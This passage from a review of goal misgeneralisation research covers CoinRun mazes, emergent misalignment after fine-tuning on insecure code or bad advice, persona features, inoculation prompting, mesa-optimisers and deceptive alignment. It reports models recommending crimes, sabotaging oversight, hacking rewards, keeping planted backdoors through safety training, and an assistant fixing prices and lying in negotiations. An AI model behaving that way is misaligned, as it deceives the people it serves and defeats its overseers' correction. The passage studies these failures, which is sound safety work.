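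In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied where the cheese could be in distinguishing levels, as Langosco and colleagues did in their maze series. They limited the cheese to a square region around the corner during training, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained with domain randomisation did badly for every region size, while those trained with regret-based methods sometimes generalised correctly without ever having trained with the cheese far from the corner. So a designer may not need to include every kind of distinguishing case, but should not rely on a few mild ones.

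### Reaching the levels and rewarding them correctly

The method assumes that training can include distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, neither regret-based method could help if the mixture contained none, because there was nothing for the adversary to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's alterations move the cheese anywhere. With this change, ACCEL generalised correctly even when it started with only ordinary levels, because it could create distinguishing ones. Designers who use this approach don't have to guess the proxy, but they need a simulator that can vary whatever the proxy depends on, which here is the position of the cheese.

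Training must also give the right reward in distinguishing cases. This is easy when a program checks whether a mouse has reached the cheese. It is harder when the reward comes from human judgement, because distinguishing cases are often unusual, and the people who wrote the rating instructions did not foresee them. If raters reward a detailed answer about robbing a shop, training on more questions of that kind will teach the model to give such answers. An adversary could make this worse by concentrating training on cases where the reward is wrong.

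Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret. That is plausible, but finding more of these levels does not correct a wrong reward. Their experiments also show that a more flexible adversary can do worse if its estimates of regret are biased.

### Advice from a language model, an expert or a description

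Other remedies are meant for cases where designers can't simply train on distinguishing levels with the right reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, both to suggest such levels and to judge what an agent did in them. They tested the idea on the maze with cheese in a region near the corner:

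1. They trained an agent in the ordinary way for two-thirds of 75 million steps.
2. They showed GPT-4 samples from 300 recorded runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
3. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but did not train it there. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs and chose the better one in each. It tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
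4. They trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts such preferences, and used its output as the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes.

They tried regions up to size 10 and compared each agent with one trained only on the ordinary reward. Their method raised the test reward for seven region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, and made no difference for the others. For larger regions, the ordinary agent already generalised fairly well, so there was less to correct.

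The method did not help for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training, because no reward can distinguish policies that act identically in every training level. GPT-4's preferences came from mazes that separated the cheese from the corner, but the agent never trained in those mazes. The language model can therefore strengthen the penalty for ignoring the cheese only in training levels where the agent sometimes ignores it.

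Although GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the mazes Nait El Barj and Sautory gave it, it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77 per cent of cases. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since half of the paths reached it. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may judge better.

Its 80 per cent success rate in finding the problem is weaker evidence than it appears. One of its answers listed eight possible weaknesses, from moving walls to irregular mazes, with the location of the cheese second. Nait El Barj and Sautory followed up only that suggestion, which they already knew was right. Designers who don't know what the agent has learned would have to test the whole list.

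An agent can also get help after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trinh and others on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty for asking an expert what to do. The expert adds information exactly when the objectives call for different actions, so this could help even if no training level distinguished them. But the agent has to recognise that it needs help. Moving the coin to the middle of a CoinRun level changes only a few pixels, and an agent that ignores coins may find nothing unfamiliar.

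A third approach, from a 2023 thesis by Starace, gives the agent a description of its task in ordinary language to shift its inductive bias towards the intended goal. A description such as "get the cheese" can separate the intended goal from the proxy if the agent has already learned from other tasks or from text what "cheese" refers to. If the agent learns the phrase only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, the phrase could just as well mean "go to the corner", so the description has the same ambiguity as the reward.

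### Training on a family of requirements

All these methods try to make one objective hold in more situations. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single objective with a large collection of separate requirements. Each requirement consists of a way of measuring loss, a set of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. They call each one a proxy because it captures only part of what the designers want. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection.

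The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. A small improvement on wide, empty roads can outweigh a serious failure in emergencies, which are too rare to affect the average much. If driving in emergencies must meet its own threshold, better driving on empty roads can't compensate for falling short.

Separate requirements would also expose the CoinRun proxy. Suppose 1 per cent of levels have the coin in the middle, and an agent that runs right misses it in all of them. Its average loss is 0.01, so it passes a single test with a threshold of 0.02. If designers write one requirement for ordinary levels and another for levels with the coin in the middle, the agent's loss on the second is 1 and it fails. The adversary in regret-based training also gives rare levels more weight, but it relies on one reward being right everywhere. Separate requirements can measure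 loss in different ways, but somebody has to think of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest training on many requirements in rounds. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, then gives more weight to those the model fails by the widest margins. They then choose one of the resulting models at random for each task. They prove that, with high probability, this collection of models meets all the training requirements if a single model can meet every requirement with a margin and each round finds a model close to the best for the current weights.

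The theorem says how many rounds are enough. Let n be the number of requirements, δ the acceptable probability of failure, and ρ the room to spare minus the largest error in training. Then it is enough to train for

32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds. With 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 24,400 rounds, each of which trains a model. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proposal has no experiments that would show how many. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the collection, so an individual model in it could still run past the coin.

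A second result gives the number of cases needed to test a finished system on new requirements. If losses range from 0 to 1 and designers want to be confident that the system misses no more than 5 per cent of new requirements by over 0.1, they could draw 120 new requirements at random and test it on 35 new examples of each. A system that does not meet this standard has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. Designers can run this check on any kind of model without knowing which proxy it learned.

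However, it is only as good as the collection of requirements. If 1 per cent of the collection involves a coin away from the wall, 120 random draws will include no such requirement about 30 per cent of the time. An agent that fails only those requirements still meets the 5 per cent standard, whether or not they are drawn. Designers therefore still have to decide how much weight to give distinguishing cases, now among requirements instead of levels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might share the blind spots of the system being trained. They leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it can be expected to meet new ones.

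## What pretraining adds in language models

A CoinRun agent starts with random parameters and learns everything from its levels and rewards. A language model usually goes through *pretraining* first, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It develops internal patterns for malice, sarcasm, Spanish and bad advice because the documents contain all of them. Developers then *fine-tune* the model for a particular job on a much smaller set of examples. If those examples fit two lessons equally well, gradient descent tends to strengthen whichever existing pattern accounts for them with the least change to the model.

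### Why existing concepts get the credit

Let f(x; θ) measure how strongly a model favours a certain kind of answer to question x, and let e be the error. A small step of gradient descent on x changes the parameters by εe∇f(x). This also changes the answer to any other question x′, by about

Δf(x′) = εe ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The dot product is large if the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. Questions about code and marriage share few words, but if a single feature for malice influences both answers, training on one answer also changes the other.

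Suppose a model's tendency to answer coding questions harmfully is m + s/3, where m is the weight on a general feature for malice and s is the weight on a weaker feature specific to code. On medical questions the tendency is just m. Both weights start at zero, and training raises the tendency on coding questions to 1. As in the linear example with k = 3, the stronger feature accounts for 90 per cent of the increase, so training ends at m = 0.9 and s = 0.3. The tendency on medical questions therefore rises to 0.9, although no training example concerned medicine.

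The weights m = 0 and s = 3 fit the coding examples just as well and leave medical answers unchanged. But the squared changes then add up to 9 instead of 0.9, and gradient descent ends at the nearer solution. It would reach m = 0 and s = 3 if the data also included good medical answers, which would hold m at zero. These numbers are invented, but research on real models has found a similar pattern. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding by Anna Soligo and others that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more easily towards general misbehaviour than towards misbehaviour in one field.

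Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the assistant. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question.

Bayes' rule shows how this could break a tie. Suppose a careful assistant leaves a security hole in 1 per cent of its code, while a generally malicious one and one that sabotages only code both do so half the time. The starting probabilities below stand for what pretraining has made plausible:

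| Character | Before training | After one insecure example | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98.9% | 64.3% | 0.1% |
| Malicious in general | 1.0% | 32.5% | 90.8% |
| Sabotages only code | 0.1% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The malicious character stays ten times as probable as the saboteur no matter how many coding examples follow, because both characters predict the examples equally well. Gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and the experiments below used thousands of examples. But the sketch fits the result from Barzdukas and colleagues, whose model adopted the Alice persona when earlier fine-tuning had included no character that answered correctly under both labels.

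### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code. Models trained on 6,000 such examples began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* and found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

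Every training example fitted both "write insecure code" and "act with bad intent". When Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the code seemed to be for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not produce the misalignment either. So neither programming nor insecure code was enough by itself, and the apparent reason for writing the code affected what the models learned.

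Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They used the language model GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field, and tested the copies on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment whichever field the answers came from. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers did not produce broad misalignment in any of the eight cases.

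Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whole texts, so the wording of the wrong answers may have hinted at a bad character. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, which provides a reward but no text to imitate. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model also became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues suggest that such a simple signal was enough to cause this because the model already had a representation of general misbehaviour.

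Models did not always learn the broad lesson. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored zero on the 44 questions, although it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight in tests of other behaviour. A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), did find emergent misalignment after a model learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Differences in the models, tasks or tests may explain the conflicting results.

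A few training examples from another field can remove the general misalignment a model learned from insecure code, while leaving much of its tendency to write such code. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with health advice, but the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often. In the terms used for CoinRun, the health questions were distinguishing cases, because training on them penalised general malice without penalising insecure code.

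Such quick recoveries can be misleading. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. After removing that difference while preserving the responses' meaning, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied.

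### Looking for the broad lesson before training

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing pattern, researchers should be able to find that pattern in the model beforehand. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each active on only some texts. They built it from pretraining text, so its features did not depend on the harmful fine-tuning examples. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one.

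The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features responded to sarcasm. The training data also fits a character who gives terrible advice as a joke, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more satirical replies than those trained on subtly wrong ones.

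Nadaf looked for a pattern of this kind in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in the network's activity came from the description. In four unrelated fields, including code, the differences lay in largely the same few directions. Their overlap was 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

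He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activity at every step. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

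Nadaf's intervention resembles *concept ablation fine-tuning*, a 2025 method by Helena Casademunt and others that removes a chosen concept from a model's activity during training. In his experiment, the model learned neither the broad lesson nor the narrow one, because the intervention also eliminated the bad advice that the data were meant to teach. The result is good evidence that the broad lesson depends on these directions, but it doesn't show that training teaches the narrow lesson instead when the broad one is unavailable.

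Removing the directions from the parameter updates instead of the activations had no effect (26.6 per cent misaligned, compared with 26.7). Whether removing a concept's directions blocks the concept can therefore depend on where in training they are removed.

Nadaf also tested whether the data favoured the broad lesson from the start. He calculated, much like the dot product above, how far the first update on insecure code would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69 per cent of question groups, it would raise the probability more than an update on the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of what the two updates had in common, and an update on harmless conversation pointed towards misalignment more strongly than either.

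After full training on the educational code, the model gave misaligned answers at least as often as it did after full training on the insecure code (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2). Nadaf did not reproduce the control result that had made Betley and colleagues' finding so persuasive. His model was small and rarely gave misaligned answers after training on code, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but the effect of apparent intent is less well established than the effect of wrong answers themselves.

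His experiment with several fields supports the idea that training favors a broad explanation more when narrow ones require more separate changes. With the amount of bad data fixed, spreading it over four fields produced more broad misalignment than the combined effects of four single-field models could account for. Similarly, in the example with m and s, if training covers four fields, each with its own faint feature, the general weight m reaches 0.97 instead of 0.9, because a narrow solution would need four separate changes.

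*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment by eroding the model's earlier safety training. Erosion can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as in one that had. With reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

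OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined features that had become weaker in misaligned models. Restoring some of them made the models behave well again, but suppressing the same features in the original model often caused little misbehavior. Both the loss of good habits and the growth of a bad character probably contribute to emergent misalignment.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

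Developers can also change which behaviors a model learns by adding one sentence to the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short math problems in capitalized Spanish. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on these answers also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. The researchers then trained another model on the same examples with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added before each one. When tested without the instruction, this model replied in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead had the reverse effect.

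The method asks for the trait that the developers want to avoid. Tan and colleagues think it works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. As in gradient starvation, this leaves little error to drive the learning of Spanish. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so training still pushes strongly towards them.

They also mixed Spanish and French examples in equal parts. Ordinary training gave a model that spoke Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably spoke French.

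The same approach worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three sets of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Even the last set, which contains nothing harmful, made models misaligned. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each set sharply reduced misalignment when the models were later tested without it. These models kept the narrow habit, whereas Nadaf's did not. Inoculation is therefore better evidence that an intervention can stop training from reinforcing a broad trait while still letting it teach a narrow one.

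An obvious alternative explanation is that the model ties everything it learns to an unusual instruction and forgets it all when the instruction is missing. Tan and colleagues tested this on insecure code with several instructions:

| Instruction during training | Effect on misalignment without it |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Much less |
| The assistant's code often has subtle errors | Much less |
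| The assistant writes code, and users often ask it to | Little or none |
| A meaningless string of characters | Little or none |

Only instructions that described the unwanted behaviour worked. The third instruction was a placebo, worded very similarly to the second. Marks and colleagues say this result is expected if training examples are evidence about a character, since writing insecure code suggests malice when nobody asked for it but obedience when someone did. They compare training on requested insecure code to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In the table of characters above, such a request would make the careful assistant as likely as the others to write insecure code, so the three probabilities would not change.

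To show that the instruction works through what the model already associates with it, Tan and colleagues created a new association. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character named Alice answers in capitals and one named Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it on answers with both traits. The instruction "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it had no such effect before the model had learned who Bob was. "You are Alice" reduced the learning of capitals much less, and Tan and colleagues do not know why.

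Inoculation depends on how well the instruction brings out the trait. Another 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and others, models training as moving a trait from its level under the instruction to the level the training signal favours. If the signal favours a level of 0.9 and the instruction already produces 0.8, the model has only 0.1 left to learn. Developers can measure what an instruction brings out before training, so they can compare many candidates with little compute. The paper found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly left less of it after training.

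*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that standard instructions often failed to produce bad advice or broader misalignment, possibly because safety-trained models refuse to follow them. Of ten rewordings, the most effective told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor. No instruction had much effect on some traits. The paper proposes replacing the instruction with adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights.

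Inoculation does not erase the trait either. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could easily bring it back, including one that mentioned only the security of the model's code and asked for nothing malicious. Inoculating one trait can also affect another. For example, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less well when the instruction asked for Spanish, although the smaller Qwen model did not. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite work by others in which similar instructions reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

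### How far the broad lesson spreads

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the effect of fine-tuning fades gradually with distance from the training data, rather than being either narrow or broad. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 questions from real conversations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question lay from the average training example in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over twelve combinations of model and data. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

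The equation for Δf(x′) predicts a pattern like this, because questions that a model processes in similar ways tend to depend on the same parameters. For bad advice, however, part of the pattern has a simpler cause, which is that the nearest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers. Open-endedness did not explain the results for insecure code.

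Misalignment depended on the form of the training data as well as its meaning. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to requests for advice. Changing the format cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Askin and colleagues also found that the task mattered more than the subject. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) and fine-tuned a model on each combination. Misalignment spread easily from medical tutoring to financial tutoring, but less easily from tutoring to critique.

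None of these studies varied the pretraining, so they can't show directly that it caused the spread. Askin and colleagues did vary it, using a small artificial language. Each prompt described a random sequence of steps, and each task had two acceptable answers, such as naming the last step or the first. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither was better. They pretrained a small network from scratch on a mixture of both answers, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer in one task and one subject.

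On the hardest task, the later lesson raised the rate of misaligned answers in other subjects by about 7 percentage points when misaligned answers made up 32.5 per cent of the pretraining data, and by about 15 points when they made up all of it. On the easiest task, the rise was between 15 and 18 points whatever the mixture. Lessons also spread more widely in tasks that the network had learned well, perhaps because it used the same computation for every subject. These results are the cleanest evidence that pretraining affects which lesson a network learns when two fit the data well, though the network was tiny and its "misaligned" answers were harmless.

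Some evidence of the same kind comes from ordinary text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the resulting assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made them behave better.

A model can also learn misalignment from examples that look harmless, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice or critique until about 83 per cent of its answers were misaligned, then had it answer ordinary questions. They removed the answers that a grading model judged to be bad and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers 58 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent before this training. When the training data came from the misaligned model's answers to mathematics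 problems instead, the copy gave misaligned answers 26 per cent of the time. As far as the grader could tell, the remaining answers to ordinary questions fitted the objective "answer helpfully", so a designer who looked only at the text would have had no reason to expect it to teach misalignment as well.

### Whether a change of persona is a change of objective

A sceptic could accept these results but deny that they concern objectives. A model that answers a question about world government like a film villain has changed its manner, as it does when it replies in Spanish, but it may not be trying to bring anything about. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the character that the toxic-persona feature produces as comically evil. The doubt is stronger because the usual tests grade single answers to provocative questions.

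The answers can also be unstable. Li and colleagues added many different random tokens, which are short fragments of text, to the end of a question, one at a time. The average harmfulness of a model's answers to the same question varied by 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the token. An agent pursuing a goal should not drop it because of a meaningless suffix.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. Langosco and colleagues drew the same distinction, between a wrong goal and a breakdown.

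Li and colleagues go further and doubt that the models have acquired an evil persona at all. If they had, they should behave like a model that has simply been told to be evil. On four models, the researchers compared fine-tuning on insecure code with an instruction to be evil and with eight examples of evil answers placed before the question:

| Method | Average correlation between distance and harmfulness | Range over the four models |
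|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

After fine-tuning, harmfulness always fell with distance from the training data, while the other methods showed no consistent pattern. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a single evil character for all questions. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because an instruction to be evil accompanies every question, whereas a fine-tuned model may adopt a bad character mainly when a question resembles its training data. Also, in Olmo, one of the four models, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning.

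Li and colleagues also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differed between models trained on advice and models trained on code. In one test on an advice-trained model, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a code-trained model raised it to 15.3 per cent. Nadaf's three fine-tuned models shared a direction, but all three had learned from bad advice. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen one of several bad characters, or one of several ways of reaching the same character, depending on the data.

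A character can have objectives, and this is the best reply to the sceptic. Marks and colleagues argue that a model simulating an assistant must represent what the assistant prefers and intends, because this affects what the assistant will do next. They give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was told to run a simulated business for profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, which takes planning as well as a tone of voice. Nobody had fine-tuned it on insecure code, so the example shows only that an assistant's character can guide a course of action. Wang and colleagues' model is more relevant, because it sabotaged oversight after learning to cheat on programming tasks.

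Shah and colleagues' definition of pursuing an objective requires competent behaviour in new situations, and very few of the experiments on emergent misalignment test for that. A better test would give the fine-tuned model a long task with tools, in which the objectives "write insecure code" and "do harm" lead to different results, and check whether the model overcomes obstacles to reach one of those results.

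Even then, it might be unclear whether the objective belongs to the network or to the assistant character it produces. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own; in the other, it is an agent that plays the assistant for reasons we can't see. If the first view is right, changing the character, for example by adding a sentence to the training examples or supplying stories about decent machines, also changes what the system pursues. If the second is right, the same changes could improve every answer in these tests without changing the underlying objective. They do not claim to know which view is closer to the truth.

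## Whether the training objective fixes the learned one

Someone who says that the training objective determines what a system learns to pursue may mean any of three things:

- Training produces a system that pursues reward itself.
- Training produces a system that pursues whatever the reward tracked, such as the coin.
- Training fixes only how the system behaves on its training cases.

Suppose a CoinRun level also had a lever that added 10 to the recorded reward. A system that pursued reward and knew what the lever did would pull it, while a system that pursued the coin would leave it alone. If training fixes only behaviour on the training cases, it does not determine whether the trained system would pull the lever.

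Langosco and colleagues' agent is evidence that the two bolder claims do not always hold. It ran past a coin that would have earned it reward, so it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward. But it was a small network with no way to represent what reward was, and the dispute is now about systems that do represent it.

The claim about what the reward tracked also doesn't single out one objective when two covary. On the training levels, the reward tracked the right-hand end as closely as the coin. The reward is defined only by the coin, but that rule isn't an input to the network. Even the weakest claim is slightly too strong, since training can stop short of the best return, and policies with equal returns can take different routes.

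### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, analyses the case in which a trained network is itself an *optimiser*, which it defines as a system that searches through possible plans or actions and chooses among them by some criterion. Gradient descent searches for parameters that give a low loss. If the resulting network searches for routes through a maze, its criterion for choosing a route can differ from that loss. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. The network is *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

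On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gives the example of a network trained to reach the end of small mazes, which is always marked by a green arrow. Engineers then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may get lost, which would be a failure of capability. If it can still solve mazes, it may go to either the end or the arrow, because both objectives would have led to the same behavior in training.

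The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, so it seems odd to define an optimiser by its internal workings. Hubinger agrees that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, but if two networks behave alike on every training maze, only inductive bias can favour one of them. He thinks one can't study that bias without asking how each network works inside. He expects training to produce search because search is a fairly simple procedure that generalises well.

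That expectation could be wrong without affecting his main point, since a network made only of reflexes can also run past a coin. Search matters more for how much harm a wrong objective does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. Better predictions normally make such an agent more reliable, but they can make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome if its scores are wrong.

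Filan also asks why engineers can't just train on the situations the system will meet in use. Hubinger replies that even a system that never stops training has to act on each new case before anyone can correct it, and that later training repairs the damage only if the mistake was recoverable.

### When a wrong objective survives by scoring well

A mesa-optimiser that understands its own training could instead do well through *deceptive alignment*, in which it pursues the training objective only as a means to its own objective. Hubinger imagines an arrow-seeker that realises training will change it if it goes to the arrow, so it goes to the end of every maze until training is over, and then goes to arrows.

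Whether an arrow-seeker gains by giving up arrows during training depends on how much it discounts later ones. Suppose it could either collect about five arrows before training changed its objective, or give up arrows for 1,000 training mazes and then collect one in each of the next 10,000. If it discounts later arrows by 1 per cent per maze, waiting is worth about 0.004 arrows now, so it takes the five. If it discounts them by 0.01 per cent, waiting is worth about 5,700, so it waits. Training corrects the impatient arrow-seeker but not the patient one, because the patient one already earns full reward.

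These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the system acquires a long-term objective before training removes it, knows that it is in training, and correctly predicts that good behaviour will preserve the objective. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others with language models that behaved well in training and badly when they were given a different date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. The researchers had introduced it deliberately, so the experiment is evidence that such a pattern can last, but not that ordinary training creates it.

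### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that trained systems usually do not aim at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as spotting rubbish and steering towards the bin. If thoughts about the button didn't contribute to the action, the press doesn't strengthen them. Similarly, even if the room had blue walls every time, few people would expect the robot to start seeking them. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because pressing would reinforce pressing, and a robot that cared about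 buttons would stop picking up rubbish.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

The main reply is that a policy aimed at reward would score better. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sets out the argument that a system aimed at anything else will sometimes score lower in training than it could have, and that training will then push it towards reward. Suppose raters misjudge 2 answers in 100. A model that always answers correctly earns 98 points, while one that predicts the raters' verdicts earns 100, so scoring favours the raters' opinion over the truth. When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in 2 per cent of levels, agents that sought the coin had about the same advantage over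 agents that went right, and that was enough to change what the agents learned.

Gradient descent can build computations that weren't there at the start. A language model begins with random parameters and no grasp of what words mean, and training gives it one. So the fact that gradient descent works in small steps doesn't rule out its producing a reward-seeker. A stronger objection is that predicting text constantly rewards a grasp of meaning, whereas clearing up rubbish requires knowing where the rubbish is, not what the button does. The dispute therefore depends on whether anything in training rewards knowledge of the grader. If the grader is always right, nothing does, and a reward-seeker gets the same reward as a system devoted to the task. If the grader has predictable flaws, a system that knows them can earn more reward.

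Pretraining also weakens the robot argument. A language model's pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders, so the model can reason about its grader from the first episodes of reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce that reasoning. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

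Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that training will produce reward-seeking. Training may contain no conflicts between the task and the reward, or too few to matter before training ends. Most people don't organise their lives around their brain's reward system, though some drug addicts nearly do. And a competent safety team could look for reward-seeking by setting traps that give a high reward for plainly violating the instructions.

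He also separates two meanings of "pursuing reward". A system might want the reward number itself, or it might do whatever would score well if someone were grading. These would lead to different behavior if the system could edit the code that computes its reward. In a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others, Anthropic's Claude rarely edited that code, even after training that led up to it. Models that cheat on programming tests usually look for unintended ways to pass, which is better evidence that they do what would score well than that they want the number itself.

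### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested the looser kind of reward-seeking, in which a system represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. If a model does this, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader and users had opposing preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise a test. In one such test, a model reasoned that it should side with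 users because graders would reward that.

Let R be the share of answers with style f. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

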